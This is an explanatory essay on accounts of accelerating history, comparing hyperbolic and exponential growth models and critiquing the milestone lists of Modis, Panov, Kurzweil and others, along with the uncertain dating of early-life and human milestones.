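# Accelerating phases of history and the limits of extrapolating them

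## What accounts of accelerating history claim

Accounts of accelerating history divide the past into successively shorter phases, each with its own typical pace or way of producing change. The usual sequence runs from the origin of life through language, farming and industry, and in many versions to computing. Some writers only describe the pattern, while others extend it to estimate when the next phase will begin or when change would become infinitely fast.

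These accounts start from the observation that the intervals between major developments have shrunk. Life existed for billions of years before any animal had language. Language came tens or hundreds of thousands of years before farming. That range is wide because speech leaves no fossils, and even the age of our species is uncertain. Lawrence Hall of Science's *The History of Human Population Growth* puts the appearance of *Homo sapiens* at roughly 200,000 to 100,000 years ago, but cites a United Nations publication for a date of about 50,000 BCE for modern *Homo sapiens*. Farming came thousands of years before industry, and industry is a few centuries old.

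The figure for industry, a few centuries, is only the time that has passed since industrialisation. The other figures, such as the billions of years from life to language, are gaps, meaning the time between one milestone (a dated event that an author chooses to mark a change) and the next. The industry figure also becomes a gap if the writer counts computing, or something else, as the next transition.

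### Three separate claims

Writers on accelerating history often don't distinguish between three claims, all of which a forecast needs. The first is that the gaps between great changes have shrunk. The second is that they shrank by a regular rule, usually that each gap equals the previous gap divided by a constant, the shrink factor α. The third is that the rule will continue to hold.

The gaps between milestones can shrink without following any rule. In round figures, four billion years passed between the origin of life and language, 100,000 between language and farming, and 10,000 between farming and industry. The second gap is shorter than the first by a factor of 40,000, while the third is shorter than the second by a factor of 10. Authors who find a steady factor use longer lists, with many more milestones between the origin of life and language.

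Cash, Chaline and colleagues (2002), in *Développement humain et loi log-périodique*, state the regular rule exactly. With α for the shrink factor, their formula amounts to

tₙ = t\* − (t\* − t₀) / αⁿ

where t₀ is the date of a starting milestone, tₙ the date of the nth milestone after it, and t\* the date on which the milestones converge. If t₀ is year 0, t\* is year 100 and α is 2, the milestones fall in years 0, 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each gap half as long as the last. An endless series of them fits in before year 100.

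The same work shows how easily a fitted rule can become a forecast. Cash and colleagues report that the formula fits the evolution of life as a whole and of several lineages, including primates and rodents. They then apply it in reverse, with lengthening gaps, to 17 stages of human development from the two-cell embryo to early adulthood. In the fitted series, each gap is about 1.71 times as long as the one before. Random dates sorted into order matched the formula this well less than once in 10,000 tries in their simulations. However, the comparison does not account for the choice of stages, which they admit is delicate after birth. They also extend the series to predict further stages at ages 32 to 33, at 56 to 60, and shortly before 100. They support these ages by noting that people peak physically at around 33 and that abilities commonly change at around 60 and 100, but this test is so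 loose that many other ages would have passed it.

Other authors accept the rule but reject the forecast. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire write within Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and humanity as a single story. They hold that a very simple function describes a list of events from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and that this function becomes infinite in about 2029. Yet they see no reason to expect unprecedented technological acceleration around that year, and instead read it as an inflection point after which the pace of change will start to fall. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues go further and call the infinite point unattainable, so the pattern must change as that point approaches.

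### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Whether a rule leads to an infinite point depends on the curve. A quantity that grows exponentially grows at a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time stays the same. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the near-exponential example of output per person in the United States, which has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that doubles it about every 41 years. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so the doubling times shorten. A logistic curve is S-shaped. It begins much like an exponential, adds the most per year when it is halfway to its ceiling, and then flattens out.

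The three can look alike at first. For example, three quantities could each start at 1 in year 0 and reach 2 in year 50.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 10) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.6 | no finite value |
| 200 | 16 | 7.4 | – |
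| 300 | 64 | 9.4 | – |

An observer in year 50 with rough measurements could not tell which column matched the growth. Even in year 99 the exponential and the logistic are still close, though the exponential has no limit and the logistic will never pass 10.

The hyperbolic column follows the formula y = 100 / (100 − t), where t is the year. Its growth rate in per cent equals its size: 1% a year at size 1, 2% at size 2, 10% at size 10. Successive doublings therefore take 50 years, 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, and the sum 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … never exceeds 100 however many terms it has. Unlimited doublings fit into one century. In year 100 the formula divides by zero, and that year is its singularity date, t\*. (The word "singularity" has other uses, such as the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, which do not depend on this arithmetic.)

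An exponential has no such date, because it is finite in every year, although it eventually passes any level. Each doubling in the exponential column takes 50 years, so the quantity needs about 20 doublings, or 1,000 years, to reach a million, and another 1,000 years to reach a trillion.

Both curves belong to one family. Roodman writes it as

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

where dy/dt is the amount that the quantity y gains per unit of time, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly size feeds back into the growth rate. With B at zero the growth is exponential. With B at 1 it follows the hyperbola in the table; for population, as *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* puts it, the absolute growth rate is then proportional to the square of the population. Any B above zero produces a singularity date, because each doubling takes the same fraction of the time of the last one.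 Roodman's preferred estimate for world output since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, at which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. Some authors keep the word "hyperbolic" for B = 1. In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that the text moved between the narrow sense and the wide one, and argued that the question of a singularity turns on whether B exceeds zero. The wide sense is the more useful one for that reason.

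Growth can also speed up forever without reaching a singularity date. In the series 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, each number is the square of the last. If each step takes a century, the quantity doubles once in the first century, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Its doubling times shrink towards zero, but its value is finite in every year. Mathematicians call this a double exponential, and Roodman notes that a 1988 model of population and technology by the economist Ronald Lee behaves this way. Shortening doubling times are therefore not enough to show that t\* exists. They must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

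People disagree about whether any real process meets that condition. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* maintains that almost every mechanism of growth is exponential, and that the exceptions arise when something outside the growing thing adds to it. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Roodman did his work, describes a mechanism that could be internal, in which a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate and so may double faster. Part of the dispute is about what counts as the growing thing. If it is the human economy as a whole, new technology comes from inside it, but if it is only the number of people, technology comes from outside.

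### How the curves look on a graph

On ordinary axes, where each step adds the same amount, exponential and hyperbolic growth both look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, so readers cannot reliably tell them apart by eye. The bend in an exponential curve is an effect of the scale, since the percentage growth rate is the same all along the curve.

A semi-log graph plots time on an ordinary axis and the quantity on a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal ratios. *Human population growth*, from the French demographic institute INED, uses one to cover a rise from about 600,000 people in 50,000 BCE to 6.5 billion in recent times. An exponential is a straight line here, a logistic curve starts straight and bends towards the horizontal, and a hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical at t\*, so the graph is a good way to check whether growth has been faster than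 exponential.

A log-log plot makes both axes logarithmic. Time has to be measured in years before a chosen date, and each equal step along the axis divides the years remaining by the same number, so the step from a million years to 100,000 is as long as the step from 100 to 10. If the chosen date is t\*, a hyperbola becomes a straight line. The hyperbola in the table is at 1 with 100 years left, 10 with 10 years left and 100 with one year left. On the same axes the exponential levels off, rising only from 3.5 with 10 years left to 3.9 with one.

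Roodman plots gross world product, the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year, against the years remaining until 2050, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie near a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as gentle waves. If the line is extended to the right, it keeps rising but never reaches 2050, because a logarithmic axis has no zero. Recent years of fast growth take up a large part of such a plot, and anyone drawing it must first choose an end date. Log-log plots of milestone lists instead show the age of each milestone on one axis and the gap to the next milestone on the other.

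### Where the idea came from

Roodman suggests that the French writer François Meyer was perhaps the first to propose a law of evolutionary acceleration covering both nature and human history, in 1947. For human history, Meyer used four dates that he thought marked upswings in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so they shrink by factors of 2.4 and 2.5. These factors are similar, but there are only two to compare, and moving 550 BCE back by 250 years changes them to just under 2 and almost 3. Continuing at a factor of 2.5 would put the next upswing in about 2010 and the convergence of the whole series in about 2183, though Roodman does not attribute this calculation to Meyer. Roodman dismisses Meyer's explanation, which drew on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, as pseudoscientific. Meyer returned to the subject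 in *The dynamics of long-term growth* (Meyer and Vallée, 1975).

*The human population* (Deevey 1960), an article in *Scientific American*, used estimates of world population instead of hand-picked dates. Its coarse series goes back to a million years BCE. Roodman describes the series, plotted on log-log axes, as rising in three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry, that roughly follow a straight line. Such a line implies that population would reach infinity around the present. The early part of the graph rests on weak evidence. The economist Hanson (2000) pointed out that Deevey's estimates never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and that Deevey cited no other sources for them, and he used more recent figures instead. Later researchers nonetheless included three of Deevey's estimates, for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, in their own long-run series.

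The word "singularity" entered the discussion indirectly through the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how technology was advancing ever faster. In Ulam's sentence, this progress seems to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's lives could not go on in their familiar form. Later authors, including Korotayev and LePoire, often print the sentence as von Neumann's own, but the wording is Ulam's summary of the conversation. The remark is poor support for any particular formula, because it includes no date, curve or list of events, and because an "essential singularity" in complex analysis is a point near which a function behaves wildly, whereas a simple hyperbola has a milder kind of singularity called a pole.

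### Milestone lists and measured series

Meyer's dates and Deevey's graph are the starting points of two kinds of account. The first kind lists milestones and studies the gaps between them; its best-known authors are Ray Kurzweil, Theodore Modis and Alexander Panov. The second uses data on population or output over time. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a single hyperbola to world population. Hanson instead described a succession of exponential growth modes, periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate.

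The two families can produce the same arithmetic. The hyperbola in the table doubles in years 50, 75 and 87.5, which are also the milestones that Cash and colleagues' formula gives for a shrink factor of 2. Roodman observes that Hanson's succession of exponential growth modes would also lead to a singularity if ever faster modes kept replacing one another without end. Korotayev and LePoire treat the resemblance between the milestone curve and von Foerster's population equation as a sign that one pattern spans billions of years.

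The resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears because the inputs differ so much. A population series gives a number for each date, which other researchers can re-estimate and correct, while a milestone list gives only the dates of events its author chose.

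## What counts as a phase

A milestone list can be no better than the criteria used to choose its events, and those criteria differ. Some authors look for a new way of storing and passing on information, some for a rise in the energy that flows through each kilogram of matter, and some for events that they or other experts consider important. Economists such as Hanson look for a lasting change in a measured growth rate.

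Language, writing, the Axial Age and the internet make good test cases because most people would call all four important, but for different reasons. Language and writing changed how people pass on knowledge. During the Axial Age, the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for a period around the middle of the first millennium BCE, people from Greece to China changed their thinking about religion and ethics more than their tools. The internet made exchanging information fast and cheap, but digital computers came before it.

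### New ways of storing information

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry looked for the steps by which living things became more complex. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their list as eight transitions: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA with proteins, eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus), sexual reproduction, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies (including language).

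The theory of major transitions combines two criteria. The individuality criterion is that units that once reproduced on their own, such as single cells, come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. The information criterion is that the way organisms store and transmit information changes. Szathmáry (2019), in *Major transitions 2.0 and human origins and evolution*, describes the theory as "two books in one" and classes language as a new inheritance system.

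*Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* objects that this double definition groups together events with different causes. The genetic code and language both changed how information is passed on, but neither created a new unit for natural selection to act on. Some biologists therefore keep only the individuality criterion. According to *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants*, the uncontroversial cases are then the first protocell, the first eukaryotic cell, multicellularity, and eusociality (colonies with members that do not breed, as among ants). This list leaves out language and everything later in human history. The stricter criterion is more coherent, but it cannot produce a series that runs from cells to computers.

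Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, keeps both criteria and calls the combination "a feature rather than a bug". He counts language under both, since it allowed large groups of unrelated people to cooperate as well as to communicate in symbols. His revised list still ends with language but has seven transitions instead of eight, mostly because he groups the same events differently. Chromosomes become a stage in the origin of protocells, sex becomes part of the origin of eukaryotes, and the origin of plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells, becomes a separate transition.

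Szathmáry's theory also includes a test that helps with the later cases. Heredity is "unlimited" when possible types vastly outnumber the individuals that ever live. Speech with full syntax already passes, because speakers can form far more sentences than people will ever say. Writing made messages last longer and the internet made them travel further, but the range of possible messages was already unlimited. Axial Age thinkers expressed new ideas in existing languages and scripts. On this reading, writing, the Axial Age and the internet are not transitions of the same rank as language.

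Bentley and O’Brien's *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* (2012) applies the information criterion more generously. It counts three tipping points in human culture alone: language, the storage of information outside the brain, and technology that accumulates and manipulates vast amounts of information outside humans. Bentley and O’Brien see external storage most clearly in the cave art and ornaments of Europe 35,000 to 45,000 years ago. They treat writing and the internet as later forms of it, so writing is not a separate transition for them either.

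Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses the same criterion on a much larger scale. He divides history into six epochs according to where information is held:

1. Physics and chemistry: in the structure of atoms.
2. Biology: in DNA.
3. Brains: in neural patterns.
4. Technology: in the designs of hardware and software.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
6. "The Universe Wakes Up": in matter and energy throughout the universe, as intelligence spreads.

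The last two of the six epochs are predictions, so four epochs and three transitions are in the past. Neither language nor writing begins an epoch, and the internet falls inside the fourth.

Three transitions give only two gaps, too few to graph acceleration, and Kurzweil does not use his six epochs for that purpose. His graph shows about twenty events from the origin of life to the personal computer, including spoken language, "writing, wheel" and city-states. He describes the selection as his own view of the key developments and gives no other criterion for it, although he does state one for the epochs.

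Even biologists who focus on early life disagree on what to include. *Early evolution without a tree of life* compares the eight transitions with the biochemist Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution, which include sight, warm blood and death, and Eugene Koonin's six transitions, which include viruses and protein folds. Only the origin of eukaryotes appears by name on all three lists. *On the Statistical Mechanics of Life* takes what it calls a more fine-grained view and reaches at least ten steps by adding photosynthesis, gene regulation, neurons and adjustable connections between neurons. Each addition can be defended as a new way of handling information or energy, and the criterion doesn't specify how finely to divide the steps.

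### Energy per kilogram

A measured quantity might remove some of this freedom. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed free energy rate density, which is the energy flowing through a system per second, divided by the system's mass. It applies equally to a star, an animal and a city.

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so it releases about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting human body uses about 100 watts for 70 kilograms, or 1.4 watts per kilogram. The brain uses about 20 watts for 1.4 kilograms, or 14 watts per kilogram. People worldwide use an average of about 2,500 watts each, counting fuel and electricity, which is about 45 watts per kilogram of human body. The figures rise from stars to animals to brains to societies, as Big History would lead one to expect.

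But the last figure depends on what counts as the mass of a society. The energy also flows through buildings, roads and machines, which weigh more than a thousand times as much as all human bodies together. Including them would put modern society's energy use per unit of mass below that of a resting human being.

Measuring energy use also gives a different list of events. Talking and writing use very little energy, and so did the debates of the Axial Age. The internet uses a small share of the world's electricity. Fire, farming and fossil fuels would appear as clear steps, but none of the four test cases would. Language may well have made farming and engines possible, but anyone using this measure would attribute the increase to farming and engines.

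A number by itself also can't determine where one phase ends. If energy use per kilogram rises from 2 to 40 over several thousand years, someone still has to decide whether that was one transition or five. In the Journal of Big History (2024), Nielsen reports that Big History has no agreed definition or measure of complexity, and that Chaisson's quantity is only one of several candidates. He also points out that writers in the field want each phase to bring a different kind of complexity, but also want a single scale on which complexity rises from phase to phase. If each kind needs its own measure, they can no longer define the sequence by rising complexity.

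### Modis and the equal-importance assumption

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, tried to avoid the problem by collecting other people's judgments. His first list had 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He then gathered twelve lists from other sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the American Museum of Natural History and *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and added a thirteenth of his own.

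The thirteen lists gave 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time bins that grow longer further into the past, choosing the bins so that each received one cluster of dates. He took the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone, which gave 28 milestones. He could calculate the complexity of only 27, because the calculation uses the gap to the next milestone and the latest one has no successor yet.

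Pooling lists averages out some personal quirks, but it also carries over the compilers' interests. Three of the lists cover human evolution and its primate background, and together they contribute 60 dates, which helps explain why the first orangutan ranks as a milestone alongside the origin of life. The milestones at 50 and 5 years ago appear only in Modis's own list, which he added partly because the others neglected the twentieth century. Of the twelve outside lists, only the one by the biochemist Paul Boyer was an answer to Modis's question about which 25 milestones were the most significant, and Modis supplied its dates himself.

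To turn dates into complexity, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

He then assumed that all milestones are equally important. If I is that common importance, ΔT the gap after a milestone and ΔC the complexity it added, then

ΔC = I / ΔT

so the complexity that a milestone added is a constant divided by the gap that followed it. In the list of 27 milestones that he published in 2003, two billion years separate the origin of life from the first eukaryotes, and 125 years separate the industrial revolution from modern physics. By the formula, the industrial revolution added 16 million times as much complexity as the origin of life. Nobody examined a cell or a factory to get that figure. It is the ratio of the two gaps.

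The assumption therefore implies that complexity grows faster whenever the gaps shrink, whatever happened at the milestones. If the internet matters less than the origin of life, its place on the list reflects a lower standard for recent events, and the formula would turn that lower standard into a jump in complexity.

A milestone's complexity also depends on which milestones are listed next to it. In the 2003 list, rock art dates from 35,800 years ago, techniques for starting fire from 19,200 years ago and farming from 11,000 years ago. Without the entry for starting fire, the gap after rock art would be 24,800 years instead of 16,600, and the complexity assigned to rock art would fall by a third.

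Modis uses the 80/20 rule to defend his assumption that the milestones are equally important. He argues that a fifth of all events account for four fifths of all complexity, so a list of only the top events will contain large ones that differ little from one another. But if a distribution follows the rule throughout, its top fifth is just as unequal as the whole, and about five of his 27 milestones would hold 80% of the importance. Modis does concede that his error estimates leave out errors from treating the milestones as equal. A later article, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), keeps the assumption as a simplification, on the ground that he selected each milestone for being transformative. That is a reason to think that every milestone was large, but not that they were similar in size.

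### Modis's list beside Panov's

Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions" at almost the same time as Modis, who was working in Geneva. Korotayev (2018) reprints both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* and finds no source in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and another nine were Russian translations.

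The table pairs entries that describe roughly the same development, with dates in years before 2000.

| Modis, 2003 | Years ago | Panov, 2005 | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Milky Way, first stars | 10 billion | – | – |
| 2. Life, solar system | 4 billion | 0. Origin of life | 4 billion |
| 3. Eukaryotes, sex, oxygen | 2 billion | 1. Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion |
| 4. Multicellular life | 1 billion | – | – |
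| 5. Cambrian explosion, land plants, insects, reptiles | 430 million | 2. Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million |
| 6. Mammals, birds, dinosaurs | 210 million | 3. Reptiles lead on land | 235 million |
| 7. Flowering plants | 139 million | – | – |
| 8. Primates, asteroid, end of dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 4. Mammals succeed dinosaurs | 66 million |
| 9. First hominids | 28.5 million | 5. Apes diversify | 25–20 million |
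| 10. First orangutan | 16.5 million | – | – |
| 11. Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 6. Hominids separate from other apes | 4.4 million |
| 12. Stone tools, *Homo erectus* | 2.2 million | 7. Stone tools, *Homo habilis* | 2.0–1.6 million |
| 13. *Homo sapiens* | 555,000 | – | – |
| 14. Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 8. Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000–600,000 |
| – | – | 9. Standardised stone tools | 400,000 |
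| 15. Human DNA types diverge | 200,000 | – | – |
| 16. Modern humans, burial | 105,700 | 10. Neanderthal culture, burial | 150,000–100,000 |
| 17. Rock art, protowriting | 35,800 | 11. Art, advanced hunting tools | 40,000 |
| 18. Techniques for starting fire | 19,200 | – | – |
| 19. Agriculture | 11,000 | 12. Agriculture | 12,000–9,000 |
| 20. Wheel, writing, empires | 4,907 | 13. States, writing, law | 6,000–5,000 |
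| 21. Democracy, Greeks, Buddha | 2,437 | 14. Axial Age, iron, empires | 2,800–2,500 |
| 22. Zero, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 1,440 | 15. Start of the Middle Ages | 1,600–1,370 |
| 23. Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 539 | 16. Printing, manufacture | 550–450 |
| 24. Steam engine, political revolutions | 225 | 17. Steam, electricity, telegraph | 170–160 |
| 25. Modern physics, radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | – | – |
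| 26. DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 18. Information revolution | 50 |
| 27. Internet, human genome | 5 | 19. End of the communist bloc, information globalisation | 9 |

Korotayev finds only one entry, the origin of life, with roughly the same name and date in Modis's and Panov's lists. Both have an entry for 1950, but Modis's is the transistor and nuclear energy, while Panov's is the shift of workers into information and services. Both also include the Cambrian explosion, when the main animal groups appeared rapidly, but date it at least 80 million years apart. One reason is that Modis's entry is a cluster that also includes land plants, trees and insects, which appeared later and make its date more recent.

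Korotayev considers the correspondence weakest between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. Flowering plants, the orangutan, *Homo sapiens* and the divergence of human DNA types have no counterpart in Panov's list for that period, and his standardised stone tools have none in Modis's. The generous pairing in the table matches six of Panov's seven revolutions in that period, and 19 of his 20 overall. But a reader who required the same event within 10% of the same date would reject most of these pairs.

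Neither list has an entry for language, the last transition on Szathmáry's list. Yet Modis had used the acquisition of speech as an example when explaining what he wanted to measure, and his own contribution to the thirteen lists paired speech with *Homo sapiens* at 1 million years ago. The two outside lists that mention speech put it at 1 million and 2.3 million years ago, which may be why no cluster is named after it.

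Modis's revised 2026 list covers only human development and has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. It now dates spoken language to 300,000 years ago, together with the emergence of *Homo sapiens*, and omits techniques for starting fire. It also puts the domestication of fire 400,000 years before *Homo sapiens*, reversing their order in the 2003 list.

### Choosing phases without knowing the dates

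The test cases come out differently under almost every scheme.

| Scheme | Language | Writing | Axial Age | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality criterion alone | no | no | no | no |
| Both criteria, Szathmáry | yes, the last | no | no | no |
| Information, Bentley and O’Brien | yes | part of external storage | no | part of external storage |
| Information, Kurzweil's epochs | no | no | no | no |
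| Energy per kilogram | no clear step | no clear step | no clear step | no clear step |
| Judged importance, Modis 2003 | no | yes, with the wheel | yes | yes, with the genome |
| Judged importance, Panov 2005 | no | yes, with the first states | yes | in part, in 1991 |

The Axial Age appears only in the lists that choose events by judged importance, and no stated criterion puts it there. Panov cites Jaspers, and a reader of Jaspers could reasonably include the period, but a historian with other interests could as reasonably choose the Mongol conquests or the Black Death.

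The number of phases varies just as widely. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) compares eight published lists of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that its expected waiting time exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. The lists had between two and ten steps, and only the origin of life and *Homo sapiens* appear in all eight. When Mills and colleagues merged overlapping entries, one list of ten shrank to six.

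Some authors choose a shrink factor first, which then determines the number of phases. The Journal of Big History issue describes one sequence with a factor of about 4.67, a constant from chaos theory, and another with a factor of about 15. Getting from four billion years ago to 50 years ago takes about twelve divisions by the smaller factor and seven by the larger. The issue's editors conclude that the field needs more precisely defined criteria.

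A useful criterion would let someone identify the transitions from descriptions of the events without their dates. Otherwise, even an honest author who expects a regular pattern can settle doubtful cases in its favour. The individuality criterion comes closest to meeting this standard. A biologist does not need to know when plants evolved to check whether their cells still reproduce as independent organisms.

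The information criterion passes only in part. We can recognise a new system of inheritance without a date, but Szathmáry calls a transition "major" only if it has large consequences for later evolution. He calls similar cases without such consequences "limited transitions", and gives animal cultures as the limited counterpart of human language. He adds that some limited transitions may still have large consequences in the billions of years to come. An observer who heard the first words could not have known whether they marked a major or a limited transition.

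Identifying phases by energy per kilogram doesn't require dates either, but it does require a rule for what to include in the mass and a threshold for what counts as a step. Someone would have to choose both before looking at the results.

Judged importance is the worst criterion for a phase. Modis drew his bins around the clusters of dates, and his definition of importance includes the time until the next milestone. Panov's entries follow a pattern that someone else could partly apply, in which one dominant form replaces another, as mammals replaced dinosaurs and farming replaced foraging. However, the pattern does not cover standardised stone tools or specify which of the many replacements in the fossil record belong on the list. The stricter schemes yield three to seven past transitions, most of them hundreds of millions of years old. The lists with enough recent entries to fit a curve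 up to the present come from people who could see the dates when they chose the entries.

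## How the phases are dated, and how uncertain the dates are

The date of a milestone may rest on carbon isotopes, a count of genetic differences, an ancient hearth or a census. These methods often date different things: the oldest surviving trace, the time when two lineages split, or the time when most people had changed how they lived. The uncertainty as a proportion of the milestone's age is fairly small for the origin of life and the invention of writing, and largest for fire and language.

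### The origin of life

Living things take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so ancient carbon with unusually little carbon-13 may come from organisms. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, finds abundant signs of life in rocks from 3.5 billion years ago onwards and tenuous signs at 3.7 to 3.8 billion. The oldest claimed evidence is graphite inside a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystal from Western Australia. Its isotope ratio is consistent with life, but Westall points out that carbon from meteorites or from reactions in the Earth's crust can have the same ratio. According to *Abiotic synthesis of graphitic carbons in the Eoarchean Saglek-Hebron metasedimentary rocks*, heat and pressure also obscure the evidence by turning organic matter into graphite, distorting the remains of microbes and driving off the lighter carbon, which changes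 the ratio.

Molecular clocks are a second dating method. Geneticists count the differences between versions of a gene in different species and convert them into time, using fossils of known age to set the rate. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to date the ancestor of all known cells. It analyses genes that had already duplicated before that ancestor lived. Every later split between species appears in both copies, so each fossil calibrates the evolutionary tree twice. The paper dates the ancestor to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. It also estimates that the ancestor had around 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern bacterium, so life must have begun earlier.

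That range understates the uncertainty, because it depends on the method. *The evolution and spread of sulfur cycling enzymes reflect the redox state* reports ages of 4.48, 4.05 and 3.93 billion years from three clock models. Looser fossil calibrations gave 5.3 to 6 billion years, which is older than the Earth. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* reports that the choice of genes also matters. A set of 381 genes gave 3.6 to 4.2 billion years, while ribosomal genes alone gave about 7 billion. Researchers reasonably discard the impossible results, but a date that appears to come from genes then depends heavily on geology. Even so, 3.5 and 4.3 billion differ by a factor of only 1.2, and the 4 billion that both Modis and Panov use lies between them.

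### Complex cells and animals

The eukaryotic cell formed when a host related to today's archaea, a group of single-celled organisms, took in a bacterium that became the mitochondrion. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) dated several stages of this process with a molecular clock. The host's lineage split from its closest known relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago. Mitochondria were in place by about 2.2 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. The transition therefore lasted about a billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. Modis and Panov each give it a single date, 2 billion and 1.5 billion years ago respectively.

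Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, objects that the clock may make the early part look longer than it was. The new mitochondria would have exposed the host's genes to damaging forms of oxygen, which cause mutations and favour genes for defence and repair. A burst of rapid change would then look like a long period of slow change. If he is right, much of the cell's machinery evolved later and faster than Kay and colleagues believe.

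The evidence for when animals first appeared conflicts even more clearly. The oldest undisputed body fossils are about 574 million years old, but rocks more than 635 million years old contain traces of fats that some researchers attribute to sponges. Researchers could use a molecular clock to choose between these dates only if they knew a date before which animals did not exist. They usually take this maximum from the age of a deposit that could have preserved animals but contains none.

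*Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) shows that the estimated date for the origin of animals closely follows the maximum age chosen. A maximum of 590 million years, based on the Weng'an fossils in China, gave an origin 590 million years ago. Maximums of about 751, 791 and 830 million years gave origins 746, 772 and 791 million years ago. Lole Durbin and colleagues then compared Weng'an with a Mongolian deposit that has similar fossils and preservation. The Mongolian deposit also contains no definite animals, although it formed 550 to 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals at Weng'an is therefore weak evidence that they had not yet evolved, and Lole Durbin and colleagues favour an origin 800 to 700 million years ago.

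Other researchers still prefer younger dates. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* gives a range of 613 to 593 million years ago. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence* dates the common ancestor of living sponges to 618 to 581 million years ago and argues that many of the supposed sponge fats may be altered products of algae. The Mongolian test weakens one argument for a late origin, and any maximum age based on missing fossils has some of the same problem.

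These disagreements matter more for the gaps between phases than for the dates themselves. The gap between eukaryotes and animals is about 0.9 billion years if measured from the last common ancestor of eukaryotes to an early date for the origin of animals, but about 2.4 billion if measured from the first split in the host's lineage to the oldest animal fossils.

### Stone tools and fire

Archaeologists date early stone tools by dating the layers around them. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* describes tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya. The oldest layer lies 2.3 metres below the level that records a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field about 2.6 million years ago, and the site spans 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* dates the earliest tools to 3.3 million years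 ago.

The oldest known stone tool is probably not the first one made. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the ages of known sites to estimate that the technology began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago, or 3.89 million if the calculation includes the tools from Lomekwi 3, another Kenyan site. Modis's 2003 list puts stone tools at 2.2 million years ago and Panov's puts them at 2.0 to 1.6 million, so both are now too young as dates of first appearance.

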